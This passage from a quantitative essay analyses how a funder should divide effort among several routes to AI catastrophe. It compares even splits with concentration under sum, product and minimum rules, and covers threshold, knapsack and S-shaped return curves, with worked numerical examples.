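Adding routes has a similar effect, because each route gets less of the budget. If three identical routes share the ten units, the even split is best only when the floor is below about 4%. Just above that, the best plan divides the budget equally between two routes and gives nothing to the third, which stays at its floor.

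The disagreement about floors therefore has some bearing on how to divide effort. Someone who thinks, as Soares does, that a neglected route almost certainly ends in ruin has a strong reason to put some effort into every route, even if returns increase steeply. A critic who thinks that disaster by any route requires many things to go wrong, and so that the floors are high, should be less worried overall but should concentrate effort more if returns increase.

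### Why small trial shifts can mislead

A cautious funder might start from the even split, move a little money, and continue only if the overall chance of survival improves. On this curve that method can fail. The slope of S with respect to u at the even split is

(1 − q)(5q − 1)/2

which is negative when q is below 1/5. So when the floor is between 1/9 and 1/5, full concentration is the best plan but every small move towards it makes things worse. The even split is a local peak, meaning that it beats all the allocations close to it.

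With a floor of 15%, for example, the ten units give these results:

| Effort on the two routes | Overall survival |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 13.14% |
| 6 and 4 | 13.04% |
| 7 and 3 | 12.83% |
| 8 and 2 | 12.77% |
| 9 and 1 | 13.29% |
| 10 and 0 | 15.00% |

A funder who moved one unit would see survival fall and would probably move it back. Moving a second and a third would seem to confirm that the even split was right. The funder would do better than at the start only after moving more than 3.8 of the five units on one route. Finding the best plan therefore requires comparing it directly with the even split.

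At a floor of exactly 1/5, as on the last of the four curves, moving one unit raises overall survival from 16% to 16.006%, a change too small to measure. Above 1/5, the effect of a small move correctly indicates whether a larger one would help. With a floor of 30%, moving one unit raises overall survival from 22.6% to 22.7%, and moving the rest raises it to 30%.

Comparing the value of the next unit of effort on each route does not help either, because when two identical routes get equal effort, that value is the same on both, whatever the shape of the returns curve.

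### Which curves pass the test

A survival curve that climbs from 0 to 1 with no floor has the same form as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is below x. Bagnoli and Bergstrom's tables of these functions therefore also show which survival curves are log-concave. Most of the standard ones are, and so is every positive power of x, however sharply it bends. On the curve (x/10)¹⁰, splitting ten units evenly between two risks gives a survival chance of about one in a million, while putting all ten on one risk gives zero.

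No curve that starts from zero can be log-convex throughout, because the first effective unit of effort raises survival from nothing to something, and no later unit can match that proportional gain. But such a curve can still be log-convex higher up. One example from the tables is the arc-sine distribution, F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x, which rises steeply at both ends. If two routes follow this curve, each needs one unit to be fully blocked, and the budget is 1.8 units, an even split gives each route a 79.5% chance of being blocked, for an overall chance of 63.2%. Fully blocking one route and giving the other 0.8 units raises the overall chance to 70.5%. Work on AI risk might have this shape if closing the last gap matters most. For instance, a DNA screening scheme may do far more good when it reaches the last few suppliers than when it reaches the middle ones. In this case, increasing returns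 justify finishing the work on one route first and then spending the remaining effort on the other.

Most of the listed curves lack a floor, so their log-concavity is only limited reassurance. Zou points out that the sum of two log-concave functions is not always log-concave, and adding a floor to a curve produces such a sum. Removing a floor is safer. Zou proves that a log-concave cumulative distribution stays log-concave when one cuts off its lower end and rescales the rest, which amounts to subtracting a floor.

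Log-convexity is easier to lose. Bagnoli and Bergstrom stated that cutting off the lower end of a distribution preserves it too, but Zou notes that this is wrong for cumulative distributions. For example, the exponential curve with a floor of 20% is on the boundary between log-concavity and log-convexity, so every division of ten units is equally good. Subtracting the floor and rescaling gives (5^(x/10) − 1)/4. On this new curve, the even split gives a 9.5% chance of blocking every risk, and putting all ten units into one risk gives zero.

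If survival is an increasing, log-concave function of useful work, and each extra unit of money buys no more useful work than the last, then survival is also log-concave in money. A shortage of skilled people, which makes each hire more expensive than the last, therefore can't turn a case for spreading money into a case for concentrating it. A large fixed cost can, because the first part of the money then buys no useful work.

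The product of two log-concave curves is also log-concave. If the same work protects against both biological and cyber misuse, and each danger has a log-concave curve, then combining them into a single route called misuse gives another log-concave curve. Relabelling them this way therefore can't create a case for concentrating effort where there was none.

### The minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, concentrating effort is never better than splitting it evenly among identical routes, whatever the survival curve s, as long as extra effort does no harm. However a budget B is divided among n routes, at least one route gets B/n or less, since otherwise the total would exceed B. The chance of surviving that route is at most s(B/n), so overall safety is also at most s(B/n). The even split achieves exactly that.

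The proof does not depend on the curve's shape, so it applies to convex, S-shaped and threshold curves. For example, on the last of the four curves in the table, the even split gives 40% under the minimum rule, compared with 20% for full concentration. Under the product rule, full concentration gives the higher figure.

But the even split may only tie with the alternatives. If every route has a threshold above B/n, every plan, including the even split, leaves overall safety at the floor. The proof also depends on the routes being identical. When they differ, the minimum rule calls for an equal chance of surviving each one, which may take very unequal amounts of effort, as with the stubborn route in the previous section.

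### A single test for the sum, the product and the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum are all cases of one formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity aggregator:

S = [(s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ + … + sₙ^ρ)/n]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ, at most 1, sets how far a high survival chance on one route can make up for a low one on another. When ρ = 1, S is the average of the survival chances, which ranks allocations the same way as the sum of the chances. As ρ approaches 0, S approaches the nth root of the product of the chances, which ranks allocations the same way as the product. As ρ goes to minus infinity, S approaches the smallest chance.

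The test follows in the same way as before. When ρ is positive, the best allocation makes the sum of the terms s^ρ as large as possible, so the even split is best at every budget if s^ρ is concave. When ρ is negative, a larger S means a smaller sum, so s^ρ has to be convex. The second derivative of s^ρ is

ρ s^(ρ−2) × [s''s − (1 − ρ)(s')²]

and in both cases the condition becomes

s''s ≤ (1 − ρ)(s')²

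Balogh and Ewerhart, in *On the origin of r-concavity and related concepts*, trace this family of conditions to a 1966 work in Hungarian by Béla Martos and note that economists now call it ρ-concavity.

The factor 1 − ρ weights the penalty for unevenness. It is 0 under the sum, so any convexity overturns the even split at some budget. It is 1 under the product and grows without limit as the rule approaches the minimum. For power curves s(x) = xᵃ, we have s''s = ((a − 1)/a)(s')², so the condition reduces to ρa ≤ 1.

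| ρ | Rule | Condition for the even split | Power curves that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum | s'' ≤ 0 | a ≤ 1 |
| ½ | between sum and product | s''s ≤ ½(s')² | a ≤ 2 |
| 0 | product | s''s ≤ (s')² | all |
| −1 | between product and minimum | s''s ≤ 2(s')² | all |
| −∞ | minimum | always met | all |

If strength on one route can partly offset weakness on another, as in Lintz's scoring of the three pillars, even moderately increasing returns favour concentration. With ρ = ½ and a = 3, putting all ten units on one of two routes scores 0.25, while splitting them evenly scores 0.125. When each route alone is enough to cause catastrophe, strength on one does not offset weakness on another in this way, so ρ should be zero or below.

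Economists who study automation use the same formula, usually written in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 for the product and 0 for the minimum. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), for example, uses it to combine manual labour, capital and the labour of checking AI output, and assumes that ρ is negative.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It models an economy in which doing a task produces data that make AI better at it. Data have diminishing returns, whose strength depends on a number η. The stocks of data on different tasks grow in balance when σ is at most 1/η, but when σ is higher, capital can concentrate on a few tasks that already have plenty of data.

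In a simple version of their model, this condition is equivalent to ρa ≤ 1. Suppose productivity on a task is proportional to the power η of its data, with η below 1, and the task gets a constant amount of capital, k. Ignoring any initial data, its stock of data after a given time is proportional to k^(1/(1−η)). The exponent is above 1, so the feedback gives capital increasing returns even though data has diminishing returns. Putting a = 1/(1 − η) into ρa ≤ 1 gives ρ ≤ 1 − η, which is the same as σ ≤ 1/η. Work on blocking a route to catastrophe might behave similarly if early results attract researchers who produce more results. A funder could then face increasing returns over a decade even if each year's spending has diminishing returns.

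### What a value of ρ between the product and the minimum could mean

The product rule is exact for independent routes, and values of ρ below zero can be exact for routes that tend to go well or badly together. One standard way to model two such routes, known to statisticians as the Clayton copula, sets the chance of surviving both at

S = (s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ − 1)^(1/ρ)

with ρ negative. This gives the product when ρ is close to zero and the minimum when ρ is very negative. Subtracting 1 does not change which allocation is best, so the test above applies without any change.

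On the last of the four curves, dependence between the routes can make the even split better than full concentration. Full concentration blocks one route, so the chance of surviving both is the chance of surviving the other, which is 20% whatever ρ is. The even split gives a 40% chance of surviving each route. The chance of surviving both is then 16% if the routes are independent, but 1/(2.5 + 2.5 − 1) = 25% at ρ = −1. The even split does better than full concentration once ρ is below about −0.35, which is fairly weak dependence. Most people who list the routes to an AI catastrophe think they are connected, so the product rule probably makes concentration look somewhat better than it is.

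## Known thresholds: block some routes fully or work on all

On the curves in the last section, every unit of effort achieved something, even if the first units achieved very little. The stepped curve is the extreme case. For a threshold T and a floor q, its formula is

s(x) = q if x < T, and s(x) = 1 if x ≥ T

Suppose there are n identical, independent routes and the funder knows T. If the funder blocks k of them, the other n − k stay at the floor, so under the product rule overall survival is

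S = q^(n−k)

Only the number of blocked routes matters. Effort that falls short of a route's threshold T, or goes beyond it, is wasted. The best plan is to block as many routes as the budget B allows, which is B/T rounded down.

For example, suppose there are five routes, each with a threshold of 20 units and a floor of 50%, and a budget of 60 units. An even split puts 12 units on each route and gives a survival probability of 0.5⁵ = 3.1%, the same as if the funder had spent nothing. Putting 20 units on each of three routes raises it to 0.5² = 25%. Concentrating further, with 30 units on each of two routes, gives only 12.5%.

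The even split stays at 3.1% until the budget reaches 100 units, when it blocks all five routes. With 99 units, each route gets 19.8 and the even split still achieves nothing, while blocking four routes would give 50%.

A funder learns nothing here from small trial shifts of effort, which could mislead on the squared curve. A funder who starts with 12 units on each route sees no change until one route has gained eight units.

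### How much the floor matters

The table shows the same five routes and 60 units with different floors.

| Floor | Even split | Three routes blocked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 9% | 8.8 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 25% | 21.9 |
| 74% | 22.2% | 54.8% | 32.6 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 81% | 22.0 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 98.0% | 2.9 |

Blocking three routes multiplies survival by 1/q³, so the proportional gain is largest when the floor is low. But at a floor of 10%, a thousandfold increase only brings survival to 1%. The gain in percentage points, q² − q⁵, is largest where its slope, 2q − 5q⁴, is zero, which happens when q³ = 2/5, or q ≈ 0.737. Survival then rises from about 22% to 54%. For n routes of which k can be blocked, this gain is largest when qᵏ equals (n − k)/n, the share of routes left open.

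A funder may find it easier to think about total risk than about each route's floor. If five equally dangerous routes carry a total risk of 90%, each has a floor of about 63%, and blocking three raises the overall chance of survival from 10% to 40%. If the total risk is 10%, blocking three raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 96%.

If the floor is zero, no way of spending 60 units raises survival above zero, including blocking three of the five routes. Cutting the threshold from 20 units to 15 would let the funder block four routes, which would double survival to 50% if the floor were 50%. With a floor of zero, survival would stay at zero until the threshold fell to 12 units, when an even split would block all five routes.

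This limits one common argument for breadth. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* considers a plan that relies on AI to solve alignment and lists eight conditions for it to work. One is that an AI capable of doing this work is not itself an existential threat. If any condition fails, the plan fails. We can treat each condition as a route and the chance that it holds without further work as its floor. If all eight floors were zero and the budget could secure only five conditions, the plan would fail whether we secured five or spread the budget thinly across all eight.

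However, the essay treats some of its conditions as likely to be true and others as questionable, so the floors are not all zero. Suppose three conditions each have a 95% chance of holding without funding and the other five each have a 50% chance. Securing the five doubtful ones raises the chance that all eight hold from 2.7% to 86%. The argument shows that a funder should look at every condition, but it doesn't show that all of them should get money.

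### Different thresholds and floors: the knapsack problem

If routes have different floors but the same threshold, the funder should block those with the lowest floors, so the worst-first heuristic is right. If they have different thresholds but the same floor, only the number of blocked routes matters, so the funder should start with the lowest thresholds. Slavík and Švígler (2026) reach the same rule in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* for an army that wants to win on as many fronts as possible. The army should start with the front that needs the least force and work up.

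The choice is harder when both qᵢ and Tᵢ differ across routes. Blocking route i multiplies the overall survival probability S by 1/qᵢ, so it adds ln(1/qᵢ) to ln S and uses Tᵢ of the budget. The funder therefore wants the set of routes with the largest total ln(1/qᵢ) whose thresholds sum to no more than the budget.

Computer scientists call this the 0–1 knapsack problem. In the usual version, each item has a weight and a profit, and the aim is to choose the most profitable set that a knapsack of limited capacity can hold. Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues (2022), in *Knapsack problems*, quote a 1957 description by the mathematician George Dantzig, in which a hiker has decided to carry no more than 70 pounds. Here the budget is the capacity, the threshold is the weight and ln(1/q) is the profit. (A floor of zero makes the profit infinite, so the funder has to block every such route before anything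 else counts.)

Suppose the budget is 100 units and there are three routes:

| Route | Threshold | Floor | ln(1/q) | ln(1/q) per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20% | 1.609 | 0.0268 |
| B | 50 | 30% | 1.204 | 0.0241 |
| C | 50 | 30% | 1.204 | 0.0241 |

Blocking routes B and C leaves only A open and gives an overall survival chance of 20%. Blocking A gives 9% (0.3 × 0.3), because the 40 units left over are too few to block either B or C. Yet A ranks first by three sensible rules, since it is the most dangerous route, the most valuable to block and the best value per unit.

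An even split gives each route 33.3 units and blocks none of them, so the chance of survival is 1.8%. A split of 50, 30 and 20, which is about as even as the average allocation in Elga and colleagues' first experiment, would block at most one route. The chance of survival would be 6% if the 50 units went to B or C, and 1.8% if they went to A.

Starting with A fails because the remaining 40 units are too few to block another route. If effort on B were divisible, so that 40 of its 50 units produced 80% of its gain in log survival, starting with A would give a survival chance of 0.3^0.2 × 0.3 = 23.6%, and ranking routes by value per unit would be the right method. The best result in the divisible version is always an upper limit for the real one, so no plan can get more than 23.6% from 100 units on these three routes. Blocking B and C comes fairly close to that limit.

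The best set of routes also changes with the budget in an odd way:

| Budget | Best routes to block | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| below 50 | none | 1.8% |
| 50 to 59 | B or C | 6% |
| 60 to 99 | A | 9% |
| 100 to 109 | B and C | 20% |
| 110 to 159 | A and either B or C | 30% |
| 160 or more | all three | 100% |

The best plan includes route A from 60 units, drops it at 100 and includes it again at 110. A funder who receives 60 units this year and 40 next year, and makes the best choice each year, will block A and then reach only 9%. To reach 20%, the funder has to plan for all 100 units from the start and accept a worse position after the first year.

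### How badly can a ranking fail?

Ranking by value per unit can do much worse than this. In lecture notes on the knapsack problem, Chekuri and Fox (2009) show that there is no limit to how far it can fall short. Their example has one tiny item with excellent value per unit and one large item that needs the whole knapsack, so taking the tiny item first leaves no room for the large one.

The same thing can happen with routes to catastrophe. Suppose the budget is 100 units, a small route has a threshold of 1 unit and a floor of 90%, and a large route has a threshold of 100 units and a floor of 1%. Blocking the small route adds 0.105 to log survival per unit, and blocking the large one adds only 0.046. A funder who follows this ranking blocks the small route first and has 99 units left, too few to block the large one. Overall survival is then 1%, whereas spending the whole budget on the large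 route would make it 90%.

Chekuri and Fox offer a simple repair, which is to compare the ranked list with the single most valuable item and take the better of the two. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best possible set. That rescues the last example, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "half" applies to gains in log survival. In terms of probability, the repaired method guarantees only

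S ≥ √(S₀ × S*)

where S₀ is the chance of survival with no effort and S* is the chance under the best plan. If S₀ is 1% and S* is 81%, the guarantee is 9%. The repair doesn't help at all with A, B and C, because A is also the single most valuable route.

Ranking is much safer when each project is small. Chekuri and Fox prove that if no item takes more than a tenth of the capacity, ranking gets at least 90% of the best possible value. A foundation choosing among a hundred small grants, each complete in itself, could probably rely on ranking, but a government could not if it were choosing among five or six routes, any of which might take half the budget.

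The alternative to ranking is to compare whole sets of routes. In general this is a hard problem. Cacchiani and colleagues describe it as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. With six routes, however, there are only 64 possible sets, and with twenty there are about a million, which a computer can check almost at once. For longer lists with whole-number thresholds there is a method called dynamic programming. It adds routes one at a time and records the best result for every budget b:

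Vᵢ(b) = the larger of Vᵢ₋₁(b) and Vᵢ₋₁(b − Tᵢ) + ln(1/qᵢ)

Here Vᵢ(b) is the largest gain in log survival from the first i routes with b units. The first option leaves route i open, and the second blocks it, which requires b to be at least Tᵢ. With A alone, the best gain from 100 units is 1.609. Adding B doesn't change that, but it makes a gain of 1.204 possible with 50 units. When C is added, the second option at 100 units gives 1.204 + 1.204 = 2.408, which is more than 1.609, so the best choice is to block B and C.

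The computation is easy at this scale, but estimating the thresholds and floors is harder, and small errors in those estimates can change which plan is best. If A's threshold were 50 instead of 60, the best plan would block A and one other route, for 30%.

Planners can rank some routes without precise estimates. If one route has both a lower floor and a lower threshold than another, an optimal plan never blocks the second while leaving the first open, because blocking the first instead would save money and raise the chance of survival.

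### The same mistake without a fixed budget

Martin and Pindyck (2015) found in *Averting Catastrophes* that choosing one danger at a time can also fail for a different reason. They considered dangers such as nuclear terrorism, climate change and pandemics, each of which would destroy part of the world's consumption. In their model, society has no fixed budget and pays for each project by permanently giving up a share of consumption.

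In one of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption, and society would be willing to give up half to avert it. Averting each of the others costs a fifth, and society would be willing to give up three eighths. On an index where doing nothing scores 1, averting only the first scores 1.33, the highest score for averting just one. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting the second and third without the first scores 1.41.

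In this case, each project makes society poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Nothing is left over, unlike in the case of A, B and C. After a suitable change of units, the projects' benefits add up while their costs multiply. In both cases, a funder has to judge large projects as a set, even if each one looks worthwhile alone.

Martin and Pindyck also show that it can be best to avert only one of two identical catastrophes. Suppose each will certainly halve future consumption unless society gives up 35% of consumption to prevent it. Welfare, which is negative in their units, is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. But if each catastrophe would destroy 90% of consumption, the same formulas give −101, −16.9 and −4.73 respectively, so averting both is best. Partial protection therefore makes sense only if the remaining catastrophe would leave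 society with something worth having, much as in the case with a positive floor.

### Unequal thresholds under the minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, overall safety equals the lowest floor among the routes left open, so the funder must block the worst route first, whatever it costs. With 100 units, blocking A raises overall safety from 20% to 30%, while blocking B and C leaves it at 20%. Under the product rule, which assumes that the dangers have no common cause, the funder should block B and C instead.

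The even split can fail badly when routes have different thresholds, although no plan beats it under the minimum rule when the routes are identical, as the previous section showed. Suppose three routes have thresholds of 10, 20 and 60 units, all with a floor of 50%, and the budget is 90. Equal spending puts 30 units on each route. This blocks the first two with 20 and 10 units to spare but leaves the third 30 units short, so overall safety stays at 50%. Spending 10, 20 and 60 units instead blocks all three routes with the same budget.

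An equal split blocks every route only if each one gets as much effort as the hardest to block needs. Here that takes 3 × 60 = 180 units, twice the sum of the thresholds. The gap grows when one route is much harder to block than the rest.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, works through the sea-wall example from Hirshleifer's story of an island. A landowner who builds higher than the neighbour wastes the extra height, and if the neighbour builds nothing, the landowner may sensibly build nothing either. Similarly, under the minimum rule, no plan for the three routes can improve overall safety with 89 units, so the funder might as well keep the money. Under the product rule, 89 units are still useful, because blocking any two routes raises survival from 12.5% to 50%.

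Brooks also objects that the island is a poor example, since an owner could build another dyke across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. The nearest equivalent for AI risk might be a country that can protect itself from a pandemic that starts elsewhere. Such protection would weaken the minimum rule for catastrophes that much of the world survives, but not for human extinction.

### When partial work on many routes is the worst choice

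With stepped curves and identical, independent routes, the even split gives the lowest possible chance of survival, and a better plan exists, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The floor is above 0 and below 1.
- The budget is at least T but less than nT.

A budget below T is too small to block any route, while a budget of nT or more blocks all of them if split evenly. If the floor is zero, every plan gives zero when the budget is below nT.

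When the routes differ and all the floors are between 0 and 1, an even split of the budget B blocks nothing if B/n is below the lowest threshold, and a better plan exists if B is at least that threshold. For routes A, B and C, both conditions hold when the budget is at least 50 units but less than 150. The second condition is stricter under the minimum rule, where a better plan exists only if the budget is large enough to block every route that shares the lowest floor.

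All this assumes that work below the threshold achieves nothing. In the earlier example with five routes, a floor of 50% and a budget of 60 units, blocking three routes gives a 25% chance of survival. The even split would do equally well if 12 units raised the chance of surviving each route from 50% to 75.8%, because 0.758⁵ is also 25%. That is about half of the possible improvement for 60% of the effort needed to block a route. If the chance of surviving each route rose linearly with effort from 50% to 100%, 12 units would raise it to 80%, and the even split would do better, with a 32.8% chance of survival overall.

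In general, if partial effort raises each route's survival chance to p, the even split beats blocking k routes when

p > q^((n−k)/n)

The lower the floor, the less partial work on all five routes has to achieve. With a floor of 10%, each route would have to reach only 39.8%. With a floor of zero, any improvement on each route is enough, because neglecting two routes would make catastrophe certain.

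Partial work can also help and still be a poor choice. Suppose the curve is

s(x) = q^(1 − (x/T)²)

up to the threshold, so that log survival rises with the square of effort. With a floor of 50%, 12 units then raise a route's survival chance to 64%. The even split gives 10.9%, which is well above 3.1% but still less than half of what blocking three routes gives.

Slavík and Švígler prove a result that covers this case. In their model, a general divides an army among several fronts to destroy as much of the enemy as possible. On each front, extra troops become more effective up to the number needed to destroy the whole enemy force there. At least one best plan then gives every front, with at most one exception, either no troops or exactly that number. Their model adds up enemy losses, but the result also holds for the product rule if log survival is convex up to each threshold.

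To see why, suppose two routes each have some effort but less than their thresholds, and move effort from one to the other. Log survival is convex in the amount moved, so it is highest at one of the two extremes, where one route has either no effort or its full threshold. Repeating this leaves at most one route with effort between zero and its threshold. With 70 units and the curve above, the best plan blocks three routes and puts the last 10 units on a fourth, which gives a 29.7% chance of survival, compared with 17.1% for the even split.

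For identical routes, convexity also makes the even split the worst way to spend a budget below nT, as long as no route gets more than its threshold. Effort above a route's threshold is wasted, so a split that exceeds it can be worse than the even one. For example, putting all 60 units on one route gives it three times its threshold and yields 6.25%.

The one partly funded route may be the most important part of the plan. Slavík and Švígler point out that a general may do best by sending the whole army to a large front it can't win instead of a smaller one it can. Suppose one route has a threshold of 100 and a floor of 1%, a second has a threshold of 80 and a floor of 30%, and both follow the squared curve. Using 80 units to block the second route gives an overall survival chance of 1%. Putting all 80 on the first route doesn't block it, but raises its survival chance to 19% and overall survival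 to 5.7%. If the curves were true steps, 80 units on the first route would have no effect.

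## S-shaped returns: how many routes to fund

The curves in the last section rise up to the threshold and then abruptly go flat. In real work, returns may well tail off gradually instead. A research programme might achieve little while people learn the field, then make quick progress, then run into problems that more money hardly helps to solve. An S-shaped curve describes this pattern, but it makes the funder's problem harder. No route is ever plainly finished, so the funder has to decide how much to spend on one before starting another.

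### The logistic curve, with and without a floor

Written as a survival curve, the logistic function is

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/w))

where m is the effort at which survival reaches 50% and w sets how gradual the climb is. The curve is convex up to m, so returns increase over the whole first half of the climb. But its slope is s(1 − s)/w, and dividing by s leaves (1 − s)/w, which falls as survival rises. The curve is therefore log-concave throughout, and the even split among identical routes is best at every budget.

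For example, with two routes, m = 5, w = 1 and a budget of 5 units, an even split gives an overall survival chance of 0.58%, compared with 0.33% for putting everything on one route, even though both allocations use only the convex part of the curve.

The answer changes if survival on each route can't fall below 25%, so that each route follows 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(5 − x)). Full concentration then gives an overall survival chance of 15.9%, and the even split gives 9.4%.

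To see how much of the curve favours concentration, let survival climb from a lower limit q to an upper limit r. The upper limit is below 1 if no amount of work can remove the whole danger. The slope is now

s' = (s − q)(r − s) / [w(r − q)]

and dividing by s gives

s'/s = [q + r − (s + qr/s)] / [w(r − q)]

Only the term s + qr/s changes with effort. Its two parts are positive and their product is always qr, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = √(qr). The ratio s'/s therefore rises until survival reaches √(qr) and then falls, which means log survival is convex up to that point and concave beyond it.

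The point √(qr) is halfway between the lower and upper limits in proportional terms. With limits of 25% and 100%, it is 50%, because survival doubles from 25% to 50% and doubles again from 50% to 100%. In percentage points, the halfway mark is 62.5%. The result doesn't depend on m or w, so it holds for both steep and gradual curves. The table compares the two halfway marks when the upper limit is 100%.

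| Lower limit | Survival is convex until | Log survival is convex until |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 70.7% |
| 81% | 90.5% | 90% |

The two marks almost coincide when the lower limit is high, because gains on separate routes are then nearly additive. When the lower limit is low, log survival is convex over only a small part of the S-curve's rise.

The convex part ends at an effort of m − (w/2) ln(r/q). If that number is zero or negative, there is no convex part at positive effort, and the even split is best at every budget. With m = 5 and w = 1, this happens when the lower limit is below about 0.005%.

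### The efficient level

For identical routes, let g(x) be the *log gain*, the amount that effort x adds to the logarithm of a route's survival chance:

g(x) = ln s(x) − ln s(0)

Overall log survival is its value with no effort plus the sum of the log gains. Now draw a straight line from the origin and tilt it until it just touches the curve of g from above. The effort at the point of contact is the *efficient level*, x*. A line from the origin to any point on the curve has slope g(x)/x, which is the average gain per unit, so x* is the effort at which that average is highest. There the next unit of effort is worth exactly as much as the average unit already spent:

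g'(x*) = g(x*)/x*

Below x*, more effort on the route raises the average, and above x* it lowers it.

If λ is the slope of the line, g(x) is never more than λx. Adding this up over all the routes gives a limit that no way of dividing the budget B can exceed:

S ≤ S₀ × e^(λB)

where S₀ is the chance of survival with no effort. A plan reaches the limit only if every route gets either x* or nothing. So when the budget is exactly two or three times the efficient level, the best plan funds exactly two or three routes. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) proves the same result for a learner who divides practice time among techniques.

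If the budget covers the efficient level on every route, the even split is best. Replacing the part of g below x* with the straight line gives a concave curve that is never lower than g, so no plan beats the even split on the new curve. The even split puts every route at x* or above, where the two curves are the same, so no plan beats it on g either.

As an example, suppose there are four routes with the survival curve

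s(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x²/(1 + x²)

One unit of effort raises a route from 50% to 75%, halving the remaining risk. The log gain is ln[(1 + 2x²)/(1 + x²)], and the tangent condition becomes

2x² / [(1 + 2x²)(1 + x²)] = ln[(1 + 2x²)/(1 + x²)]

The solution is x* ≈ 0.83, and λ is about 0.412. The √(qr) rule doesn't apply because this curve isn't logistic in effort. Its log survival stops being convex at 0.48 units, where survival is 59%. The table gives overall survival for two budgets, with equal effort on each funded route.

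| Routes funded | Budget of 1.68 | Budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| four | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| three | 11.9% | 27.6% |
| two | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| one | 10.9% | 12.1% |

A budget of 1.68 is about twice the efficient level, so funding two routes is best. The limit S₀ × e^(λB) is also 12.5% to one decimal place, so no uneven split could do noticeably better. A budget of 4 is more than the 3.33 units needed to bring all four routes to the efficient level, and the even split is best.

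With stepped curves, funding a route blocks it, but with the S-shaped curve used here, a route funded to its efficient level still has a 29.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The funder stops at that level because further effort does more good on a neglected route.

Budgets are rarely an exact multiple of the efficient level. On this curve, the best plan funds one route up to a budget of 1.18, two up to 2.04, three up to 2.88 and all four beyond that. This is close to dividing the budget by 0.83 and rounding to the nearest whole number. Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, prove a rule of this kind for identical S-shaped curves that are antisymmetric, meaning that the upper part is the lower part turned upside down. If no item has a cap below the budget, the best plan divides the budget equally among B/x* items, rounded up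 or down, so only those two plans need comparing. They became interested in the problem through the drawing of American voting districts, where the chance that a district elects a Black representative follows an S-shaped curve as the Black share of its voters rises.

The rule is exact for a logistic survival curve with a lower limit. Replacing s with qr/s leaves the curve's formula for s'/s unchanged, so log survival is antisymmetric about √(qr). Fravel and colleagues also show that the tangent point lies between the effort at which the convex part ends and twice that effort. On the logistic curve with a lower limit of 25%, the convex part ends at 4.3 units, so the efficient level must be between 4.3 and 8.6 units, and it is about 6.

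When the budget grows, the best split can give less to routes that are already funded. In the worked example, two routes get 1.02 units each when the budget is just below 2.04 units, and three routes get 0.68 each when it is just above. A funder can't usually take back what a research group has already spent, but this makes little difference when the curves are smooth. Suppose a funder has spent one unit on each of two routes and then receives a third unit. Spending it on a third route gives 21.1%. If the funder had planned for all three units from the start, putting 0.75 on each of the four routes would have given 21.4%. A similar lack of foresight lowered the result far more with routes A, B and C.

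### What to do with a remainder

At most one funded route should be in the convex part of the log-gain curve. If two identical routes were both there, moving effort from the one with less to the one with more would raise log survival, as with the partly funded routes in the last section.

This still allows one poorly funded route, and whether it is a good idea depends on how sharply the curve levels off. In the worked example, suppose the budget is 1.9, enough for two routes at the efficient level with about 0.24 units left over. There are three obvious plans:

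- Putting the remainder on a third route gives 13.1%.
- Sharing the whole budget equally among three routes gives 13.3%.
- Sharing it equally between the original two gives 13.6%.

The last is best because two routes at 0.95 are still gaining at a good rate, whereas the first 0.24 units on a new route achieve very little.

If the curve stops abruptly at a threshold, effort beyond it is wasted, so any remainder should go to another route. In the last section's example, where log survival rises with the square of effort up to a threshold of 20 units, the best use of 70 units was to block three routes and put the last 10 units on a fourth, which gave a 29.7% chance of survival. The best equal split, 17.5 units on each of four routes, gives 26.1%.

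That example conflicts with a published result. Srivastava and Bullo (2011), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, state that for identical S-shaped curves the best plan always divides the resource equally among some number of items. Their proof assumes that every funded item lies on the concave part of its curve, but a fixed budget guarantees this for all but one of them. Their definition also requires a smooth curve, and the curve here has a corner at the threshold, but rounding it off slightly would not change which plan is best. So equal shares need a further condition, such as the symmetry that Fravel and colleagues assume.

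### A lower floor means a lower efficient level

The worked example has a floor of 50%. To vary the floor and keep the same shape, let

s(x) = q + (1 − q)x²/(1 + x²)

One unit of effort still removes half the remaining risk, whatever q is. Solving the tangent condition again gives these results:

| Floor | Efficient level | Survival of the route at that level | Budget that brings four routes to it |
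|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 94.9% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 70.5% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 28.0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 4.5% | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

For low floors, the efficient level is close to 1.98√q, so it approaches zero as the floor does. When a route starts at 1%, a fifth of a unit adds 3.5 percentage points, which multiplies survival by 4.5. The same improvement on a route that starts at 50% would multiply survival by only 1.07.

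With one unit to spend and a floor of 50%, a funder should put it all on one route, which gives a 9.4% chance of survival, compared with 7.9% from an even split. With a floor of 1%, the funder should split the unit among all four routes. This makes survival about 43 times more likely than concentrating does, but the chance is still only 0.002%.

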